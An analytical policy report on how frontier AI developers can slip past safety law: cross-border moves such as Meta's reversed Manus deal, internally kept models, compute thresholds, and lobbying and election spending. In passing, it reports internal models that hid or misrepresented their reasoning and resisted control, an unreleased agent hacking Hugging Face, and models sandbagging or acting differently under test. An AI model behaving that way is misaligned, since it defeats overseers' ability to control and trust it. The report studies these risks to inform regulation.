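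Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. It said Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would stop operating in China, which addressed the most likely American objections. No US authority is publicly known to have opposed the purchase.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the transaction "complied fully with applicable law". China blocked the deal that spring on national security grounds, even though Meta is American and Manus was by then based in Singapore.

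Meta began to comply, barring Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing The Information, reports that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Together, these plans would have reversed both the sale to Meta and Manus's move to Singapore.

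On August 11 Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It told some users that, to meet regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world", it would delete the data they had generated since the purchase. In *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, an article for the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2026) called the outcome a "rare unwinding" of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

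The public reports do not explain why Meta gave in, but China had several ways to apply pressure. Engineers had developed Manus's technology there, and some of its early investors were Chinese. Meta also had business in China to protect. Customers there, mostly companies advertising to people abroad, brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024, which was 11% of its total and nine times the price of Manus. A buyer with no Chinese revenue might have resisted for longer.

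China's intervention was unusual because Manus had already left the country, but governments often block sales of technology companies for security reasons. The United States made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020.

### What moved and what the law followed

| | Stability AI | OpenAI | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was in another place | The computation used for training | A new legal base within the EU | The headquarters and some of the people |
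| Rule that lost its hold | UK copyright law on the copying done in training | Italy's power to decide a cross-border privacy case | None that stopped China from acting |
| Rule that still applied | UK trade mark law, and copyright law on images generated in the UK | The GDPR, with Ireland in the lead | China's controls on technology and investment |
| Who could still act | British courts over outputs, and courts where the training took place | Ireland's regulator, and others in an emergency | China, and Singapore as the new home |

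The simplest of the three arrangements let a company avoid the most law. Stability only had to use servers in another country, and Getty's main claim failed because there was no evidence that any copying took place in the UK. OpenAI changed its regulator but not the law it had to follow. Manus moved its headquarters and cut its Chinese workforce, but it still could not complete a sale that Beijing opposed.

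The difference comes from what each rule depends on. UK copyright law depends on where the copying happens, and a developer can do that almost anywhere. The GDPR covers people in Europe, so it applies to a company for as long as the company serves them. China based its claim on where the technology came from, which a company cannot change afterwards.

Frontier safety laws could use any of these connections. A law that covered only training runs within a country's borders would be about as easy to avoid as UK copyright law was for Stability. California's SB 1047 would have been harder to avoid, because it depended on where a developer did business. A law based on a technology's origin would reach furthest, but it is better suited to keeping a technology at home than to making it safe. China's order, for example, kept Manus away from an American buyer but did not require anyone to test the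 agent.

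## Models kept inside the company or below legal thresholds

A frontier developer can avoid some safety duties without moving anything abroad. It can keep a model for its own staff, because many duties begin only when a company releases a model or places it on the market. It can also train the model with less computation than the legal threshold. A company may do either for reasons unrelated to regulation, and the duties still would not apply.

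### What companies do with unreleased models

Internal deployment means using an AI system only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how such a system can differ from the public version. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. The system may also be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

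Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how American and European rules deal with this:

- Scope: the rules do not clearly separate exempt research from regulated use.
- Timing: companies assess a model at fixed points, but an internal model can change every day.
- Information: regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it a little more each day on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company owes no new disclosure until its next regular report.

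A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. An internal model may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, because it doesn't attract the users, journalists and outside researchers that a released model does. By contrast, nuclear inspectors work inside the plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

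Copying those industries could have drawbacks. A report on an unreleased model can contain trade secrets or help an attacker, and a broad definition of internal use could burden ordinary research. When California was considering SB 53, three trade groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

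### How four laws treat internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act covers most internal models, even though its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. A company puts an AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its "own use", and under Recital 97 a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. On this reading, a developer that connects a model to its internal coding tools would have the same duties as one that sells access.

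The recital is less clear. It also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This last point supports the Commission's position, since frontier models are the most likely to have systemic risk. But recitals are not binding, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

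The Act's research exemptions raise a similar problem. One covers systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper reasonably conclude that speeding up work on a commercial model does not qualify. Another covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. If researchers test a coding agent by letting it do their work, it may be impossible to say when testing ended and use began.

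SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party", so the public transparency report is due only when outsiders get access. But a large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

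New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. None of the three states defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether the word covers a model that ten researchers use all day, or one that runs unattended in thousands of copies for a week. The states also receive summaries rather than test results, so they have little to check a company's account against.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
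|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that bring in internal use | "own use" | "use it extensively internally" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Regular report on internal risks | None | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | Confidential summary |
| How the authorities learn who is covered | Provider notifies the Commission when a model reaches the threshold | No registration | Registration, renewed every two years | Registration from 2027, renewed every year |
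| Required outside audit | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly put the duties covering internal use of models in the section of the law that the auditor must check. From 2028, an outside auditor will therefore see whether a company carried out the internal reviews it promised. In the other states, an employee may be the only person able to report that a company skipped them.

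Registration reveals little about the capabilities of models that a company keeps for internal use. Like New York, Illinois requires large developers to register before developing a frontier model in the state, but the registration statement mainly identifies the company and its owners.

Location also matters more for an internal model than for a product. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A developer that runs an unreleased model entirely in Texas could argue that the Act does not cover that model, even if it sells an older one to New Yorkers. SB 53 has no similar limit, and most leading American developers are headquartered in California anyway.

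### The debate over releasing the strongest models

The treatment of internal models became an urgent question in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it.

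Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

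Holding back a model that a company cannot control may well be prudent, because it keeps the model away from criminals and careless customers. Nothing in the Axios report suggests that either company wants to avoid a legal duty. But whatever the motive, a developer in any of the three states that never deploys a model never has to publish a transparency report on it. The public could therefore learn less about the models that most worry their developers than about other models.

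Secrecy about unreleased models matters partly because they can harm outsiders. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had not been released, and a thief could steal an unreleased model's weights.

A company could still earn money from a model it keeps internal. Mills describes the idea of giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. If customers give the model instructions through such a product, the company has probably deployed it, but if the company runs the model itself and sells only the result, such as a proof or a drug design, it can argue that no third party used the model.

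Legislators could close this gap by requiring the same risk report at release or at the start of extensive internal use, whichever comes first. The report for an unreleased model could stay confidential. A company that held back a dangerous model would then face about as much scrutiny as one that released it. The duties for internal use should not be much heavier than those at release, though, because heavier duties would give companies a reason to release models they would rather keep internal.

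### How to estimate training compute

A company can also stay outside these laws by training a model with less computation than the threshold. Engineers estimate the computation used to train a language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it uses.

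The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the three state laws begin at 10^26. The table applies the rule to two invented models. It assumes that 20% of each model's total computation comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
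| Pretraining, by the rule | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Total with later training | About 1.1 × 10^25 | About 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Above the EU threshold? | Only with later training | Yes |
| Above the state threshold? | No | Only with later training |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the 20% share as the top of a range reported by industry observers in mid-2025. Observers expected the share to grow as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For models near a threshold, the counting rules can determine whether the law applies.

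### What counts toward the threshold

California and Illinois count the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies". New York took much of its wording from California. The EU counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and a recital of its AI Act includes computation for anything meant to improve the model before deployment.

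| Computation | EU AI Act | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own later training | Counts | Counts |
| Making synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes | Counts, according to a recital | Not mentioned |
| Another firm's changes to the model | That firm may become a provider if it uses more than a third of the original amount | Do not count against the original developer |
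| Answering users' questions | Does not count | Does not count |

Both California and EU rules leave a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose Model B's developer publishes the weights, and a second company uses 10^24 operations to train the model to be better at hacking. That is less than 1% of the original computation. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so the second company is far below the threshold. The first company is not responsible for changes it did not make. The second company would also fall below the one-third threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, at which a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties.

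Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions for regulators. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so regulators would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. They would also have to decide how to treat experiments that used a lot of computation but did not improve the model. And if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, a developer might use it to train an equally capable model below the threshold.

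States could answer each question differently, and the answers could affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Model B would fall below 10^26 if its developer could justify leaving out about 12% of the total compute.

### Computation spent on answers

Inference is the computation a model uses to answer a question. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Model A needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it needs about 2 × 10^17. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute and legal status stay the same.

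Legislators set the thresholds when developers made models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's reference to computation used for training would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations takes only 10^24 if the model uses much more computation on each answer. In a real case, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini was unlikely to have crossed 10^26.

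If all inference counted toward the total, a popular chatbot could cross any threshold by answering enough questions, without becoming more capable, and its developer could not predict when. A limit on the computation available for a single task would correspond more closely to the risk, but customers can split a task into parts.

The EU has two partial answers. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Under the code of practice, a large increase in inference can also require a provider to update its report on a model the rules already cover. The three states have no power to add individual models.

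A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model while covering many large ones that are no longer near the frontier.

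### Has any developer avoided a threshold on purpose?

There is no public evidence that a developer has shaped a model to stay below a legal threshold, but researchers have shown that one could. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four methods: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more computation for inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that companies "may have an incentive to game the system", but give no example of one that did.

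Capable small models are weak evidence that developers are avoiding legal thresholds, because small models are also cheaper and faster to run. An internal document that discussed the threshold as a design target would be much stronger evidence. So would an unusual number of models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, just as taxpayers' reported incomes sometimes cluster below a tax threshold. Outsiders would struggle to spot this pattern because many developers do not publish their training compute.

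The largest developers also have a fairly weak incentive to stay below the threshold. A company that already has one model trained with more than 10^26 operations must keep its safety framework anyway, so making a second model smaller would spare it only the duties specific to that model. Giving up capability to avoid a transparency report would make little sense when competitors are close. The incentive is probably stronger for a company whose only large model is near the threshold.

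### Capability tests and revenue thresholds

A law could drop the compute threshold and apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, such as helping to build a biological weapon. This would target the danger itself and could cover small models. But a company would not know whether the law covers a model until it tested the model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to test. Scientists also disagree about how to measure some relevant properties, such as a tendency to deceive. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

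Capability tests therefore work better as a requirement for companies the law already covers than as a way to decide which companies it covers. A regulator could also require tests of every model above a low compute threshold, which would remove the incentive to avoid testing but would burden more small developers.

Revenue is easier to measure, and the state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary. The usual objection to a revenue threshold is that a small firm can build a powerful model, as the trade groups said of DeepSeek.

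Another weakness of the revenue test is that, in all three states, the $500 million threshold also applies to the internal-use duties. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it only for research and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not have to publish a framework or send the state summaries of internal risks. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the states would know little about the company before one occurred.

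### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A laboratory with no sales would be covered if it spent that much. Ball was about to join the White House's science office when they wrote the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

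They compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug once because the pill does not change after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it makes a mistake. AI developers also keep changing their models and connecting them to other systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than separately, for instance if a capable agent lacks sensitive knowledge of biology and a weak model has it.

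Under this approach, a company would regularly report new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any model it was training, storing or using. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was "new" or whether internal use was "extensive". The rules could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

A company might try to divide its research spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply is persuasive about splitting a company but less so about accounting, because a developer could classify some research as product engineering, and officials would need to inspect its books to challenge the classification.

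They are more concerned by a second objection, that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company that spends $50 million could create a serious risk without being covered. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier and suggest a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure. A compute threshold would not necessarily cover that company either, so legislators might need rules for particular dangers, such as California's screening requirement for gene synthesis.

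State laws already mix the two approaches. They use a model's compute to decide which developers are covered, then require the larger ones to maintain company-wide safety procedures. The FRONTIER Act would add a test based on AI spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixture like this a sensible intermediate step. I think the best version would cover any company that met either the compute test or the spending test, because if both were required, a company could avoid the law by staying below one threshold.

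Company-wide rules still depend on someone being able to check that companies follow them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine internal deployment, security and decision-making as well as released products. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say this is not yet technically feasible. An auditor today could therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures for the models it disclosed, but could not be certain that the company had disclosed all its models.

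## Effects on the oversight of frontier AI, and ways to limit arbitrage

Legislators could close many of the gaps described so far by tightening a definition or adding an audit, but a government that does so alone may worry that companies will invest elsewhere. One prediction is that governments will compete for AI companies by cutting their rules until none has strong ones. The opposite prediction is that the rules of one large market will spread to all the others.

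### A race to the bottom

Suppose countries A and B are the same size and both have strict AI safety laws. Each gets $10 billion a year in benefits from its AI companies. If only one country relaxes its law, it attracts $4 billion of those benefits from the other. But careless development in either country causes $3 billion of expected harm in each, because a dangerous model can hurt people far from where it was made.

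| Yearly result, in billions of dollars | B keeps its rules | B cuts its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A cuts its rules | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains $1 billion by cutting its rules, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut, and each ends up with $4 billion instead of $10 billion. More generally, a government gains from cutting its rules whenever

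G > H

where G is the benefit it attracts from abroad and H is the harm that its own companies' carelessness does at home. The harm to the other country does not enter its calculation.

The result assumes that companies move in response to lighter rules, that the rules apply only where a company develops its models, and that the two governments can't make a binding agreement. If both countries instead apply their laws to everyone who sells there, moving saves a company much less, and G might fall to $1 billion. Cutting the rules would then leave A with $8 billion instead of $10 billion if B stays strict, and $4 billion instead of $6 billion if B doesn't, so both countries would keep their laws.

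The size of G is therefore the main point in dispute. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers facing burdensome audits might move to places with fewer restrictions, which would make avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage, but it gives no example of a developer that has done this. The American states have not behaved like A and B either, because Illinois, the last of the three to pass a frontier safety law, added a duty instead of undercutting the others.

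### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through the market. Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce rules and willing to make them strict. The rules must concern something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Finally, it must be cheaper for a company to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

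The EU meets the first condition easily, and a company can't move its European customers elsewhere. Enforcement is more doubtful, because the AI Office has few evaluators.

Whether the last condition holds depends on the duty. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the tests the EU requires cost $20 million. No developer would train a second model for the rest of the world to save $20 million, so everyone gets the tested one. But a developer can switch off labels on AI-generated pictures outside Europe at almost no cost. Duties that affect how a company trains or tests a model should therefore spread much further than duties about how the finished product behaves.

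Even then, the test results may not reach other governments. A developer can test one model for the whole world and send the risk report only to the AI Office. People in Brazil would benefit from any fixes the developer made, but their government would not learn which flaws remained. The Brussels effect can therefore make products safer in countries with no AI law without giving those countries any oversight.

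### Arbitrage or fragmentation

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) doubt that either prediction will hold everywhere. In their account, governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies play governments against each other and sometimes try to capture the rules. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules when each country applies its own only within its borders. Extending those rules to everything that affects a country's people makes arbitrage harder, but it subjects companies to overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties.

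Common rules would reduce both problems. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to try setting them in small clubs, but think high stakes and differing interests will keep pushing governments towards isolationism. Together with the two simpler predictions, this leaves four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Recent developments that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Governments cut their rules to attract companies | The EU delayed its high-risk duties, though not its frontier duties |
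| One market's rules spread | Companies follow the strictest large market everywhere | Most leading American developers signed the EU code of practice |
| Clubs | Similar governments adopt common rules | California, New York and Illinois passed closely related laws |
| Isolation | Each power keeps control of its own technology | China reversed the sale of Manus, and the US restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 |

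Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, summarises their forecast as a largely fragmented world with occasional harmonisation. This fits events so far, but the main objection is that it would fit almost any mixture of events. The framework identifies the pressures without predicting how strong each will be. It also draws its lessons from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, where regulators deal with many more companies than the handful that train frontier models. It may be much easier to agree on rules for so few companies.

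### Does deregulation make a country safer?

In the game above, a country gains by cutting its rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes that this is true of AI. He criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Companies have encouraged that belief. When OpenAI asked the White House for preemption in March 2025, it also warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

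According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

- Lasting leads: the time a country gains by deregulating must give it an advantage that lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- Costly rules: safety rules must slow companies down substantially. He argues that clear rules often help them, because uncertainty about liability discourages investment.
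- Greater security: arriving first without safeguards must make the country safer. He expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

If he is right, G is close to zero and H is large, so a government should keep its rules even if its rival drops them.

His first reply is the easiest to challenge. A gap in test scores between released models is weak evidence about the models that companies keep for themselves. A short lead could also be decisive if AI speeds up its own development, which was one of Dario Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. A government that believes this will not be reassured to learn that its rival is only a few months behind.

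His second reply relies heavily on environmental rules, as he acknowledges in a note. The review he cites there found that such rules can encourage cleaner technology, a narrower claim than that they speed up innovation in general. Abiri's third reply is stronger, because an escaped or stolen model can harm the country that built it. But that argument supports security and testing rules much more than it supports other rules that a company might call burdensome.

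### Evidence from factories, banks and taxes

Economists have measured how companies respond to differences between rules in several older industries. The results vary with what a company has to move.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, the 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that Abiri cites, concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. One of the better studies of relocation is the economist Rema Hanna's 2010 analysis of American multinationals between 1966 and 1999. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on counties with dirty air, so Hanna could compare companies that had plants in those counties with companies that didn't. The stricter rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated companies did not turn to developing countries in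 particular, though they should have if they were simply looking for the weakest rules.

Lending can shift between banks more easily than factories can relocate. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied British capital requirements from 1998 to 2007. These requirements set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, and regulators set a different one for each bank and changed it over time. When they raised a bank's requirement, it lent less. British branches of foreign banks were exempt because their home countries supervised their capital. These branches lent more in response, which offset about a third of the reduction.

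Profits move most easily, because a company can often shift them by changing a contract between two of its subsidiaries. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman compared foreign-owned companies in tax havens with local ones. The foreign-owned companies reported far more profit per dollar of wages, and the economists treated the excess as profit earned elsewhere. They estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to havens in 2015. This may be an overestimate, because the method assumes that the foreign-owned companies would otherwise be about as profitable as the local ones.

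These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that companies change their arrangements on paper much more readily than they relocate physical facilities. The AI cases fit this pattern. Stability AI used rented servers abroad, and OpenAI gained a new lead regulator by opening a subsidiary, but no frontier developer is known to have moved its laboratory to avoid a safety law.

Two features of frontier AI make relocation even less attractive. Few places can supply the enormous number of scarce chips a developer needs and the electricity to run them. Developers also have to earn back billions of dollars, mostly from customers in rich countries whose governments can set conditions for selling there. This need for customers is a weaker constraint on a company that gives its models away, and it does not apply to a model that the company never sells.

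Leakage may undermine AI safety rules more than banking rules. If a third of a banking rule's effect leaks away, the rule still achieves two-thirds of its purpose. But a single badly controlled AI model could cause a catastrophe even if every other developer complied.

### Lobbying in 2026

Companies that can't easily leave have more reason to influence the rules where they are. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The campaign group Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026.

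Companies that specialise in AI account for much of the recent growth in lobbying spending. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. Meta had spent only slightly less a year before, at $5.8 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

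The totals are a poor guide to what the companies wanted. Meta also lobbies on issues such as privacy, trade and online safety. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects it lobbied on. Some of that money probably went towards lobbying for stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that was no longer true by the 2026 elections.

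### The November elections

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the midterms.

Leading the Future, the network that campaigned against New York's Alex Bores, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Its main opponent is Public First, which favours binding rules for frontier developers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according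 to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's staff, including Amodei, gave separately to the network's super PACs.

By November 6, groups favouring stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million on federal candidates and groups favouring lighter rules had spent $27.9 million, according to the tracker that Gage uses. A different tracker put the total at $79 million. The first tracker covers only direct spending for or against federal candidates, so Leading the Future probably spent much more than that tracker shows. The network started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

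The most expensive fight was the June primary for a House seat in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress but did not gain an ally.

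In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. It lost all three competitive races that Gage counts, including the Senate race in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI groups' spending for the losing candidate there at nearly $4.1 million. On the other side, Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, win a seat in the House.

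### Spending and influence

A political network can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes this pattern at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future resembles. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

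The swing toward Democrats also makes the safety groups' record hard to interpret. Two groups spent against politicians they considered too close to the AI industry, and every target lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First offers a better comparison because it supported both parties. Of the Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The money for both came from the same network, so party probably mattered more than the money.

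The scale of the spending is another reason for caution. Outside groups reported spending $4 billion on House and Senate races by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026). The $72.3 million from AI groups was less than 2% of that.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a voter can consider AI important and still vote for their usual party. Local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

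Money can also influence politicians without changing who wins. A 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder looked at about 40 studies of how members of Congress vote. In roughly three out of four cases, campaign contributions had no significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. But a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that donors get more access to officials. They had a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group said the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them.

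So money may secure access to lawmakers more reliably than it secures their votes. A company with access can explain a technical problem or propose the wording of an exemption, and a later vote on the whole bill would not reveal its influence. Lawmakers may also be swayed by fear of industry money. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about it after Leading the Future's losses, and expects Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. Nobody has yet shown that election spending changed a particular clause of a frontier safety law. The best place to look for evidence would be New York, where Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with his bill.

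### Executives who asked for settled rules

Many technology investors had supported Donald Trump in 2024 because they expected light regulation. In early June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for vetting advanced models. Before the process began, his administration imposed the export controls on Anthropic, then pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners.

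According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process". *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that companies were nervous that pressing the White House for answers could lead to more controls.

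The executives asked for predictable rules, which are not necessarily strict. A formal process could approve nearly everything. Most of the executives spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check how many had previously argued for deregulation. But the episode undermines an assumption of the race to the bottom, that companies always prefer the place with the fewest rules. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model may well prefer a known three-month review to a country with no review and an official who can stop the release without warning. A government could attract such a company by making its rules clearer instead of weaker.

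### Five remedies

Most proposals for limiting arbitrage work against some of its forms and leave others alone.

| Remedy | What it would limit | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rules | Relocation by companies that need the market | Reclassification, and models that the company never sells |
| Mutual recognition with a minimum standard | Substituted compliance under weak foreign rules | A company's choice of the lightest regime above the minimum |
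| Expiry dates | Permanent exemptions, immunity and preemption | Relocation and reclassification |
| Disclosure of lobbying | Secret requests for exemptions, delays, immunity or preemption | Open requests, and anything a company can do under existing law |
| International agreement | Relocation between members | Relocation to other countries, and carve-outs at home |

#### Market-access rules

In the game described above, market-access rules ended the race by reducing what a country could gain from weaker laws. These rules have less effect in small markets and on free models, such as the ones Meta withheld from Europe.

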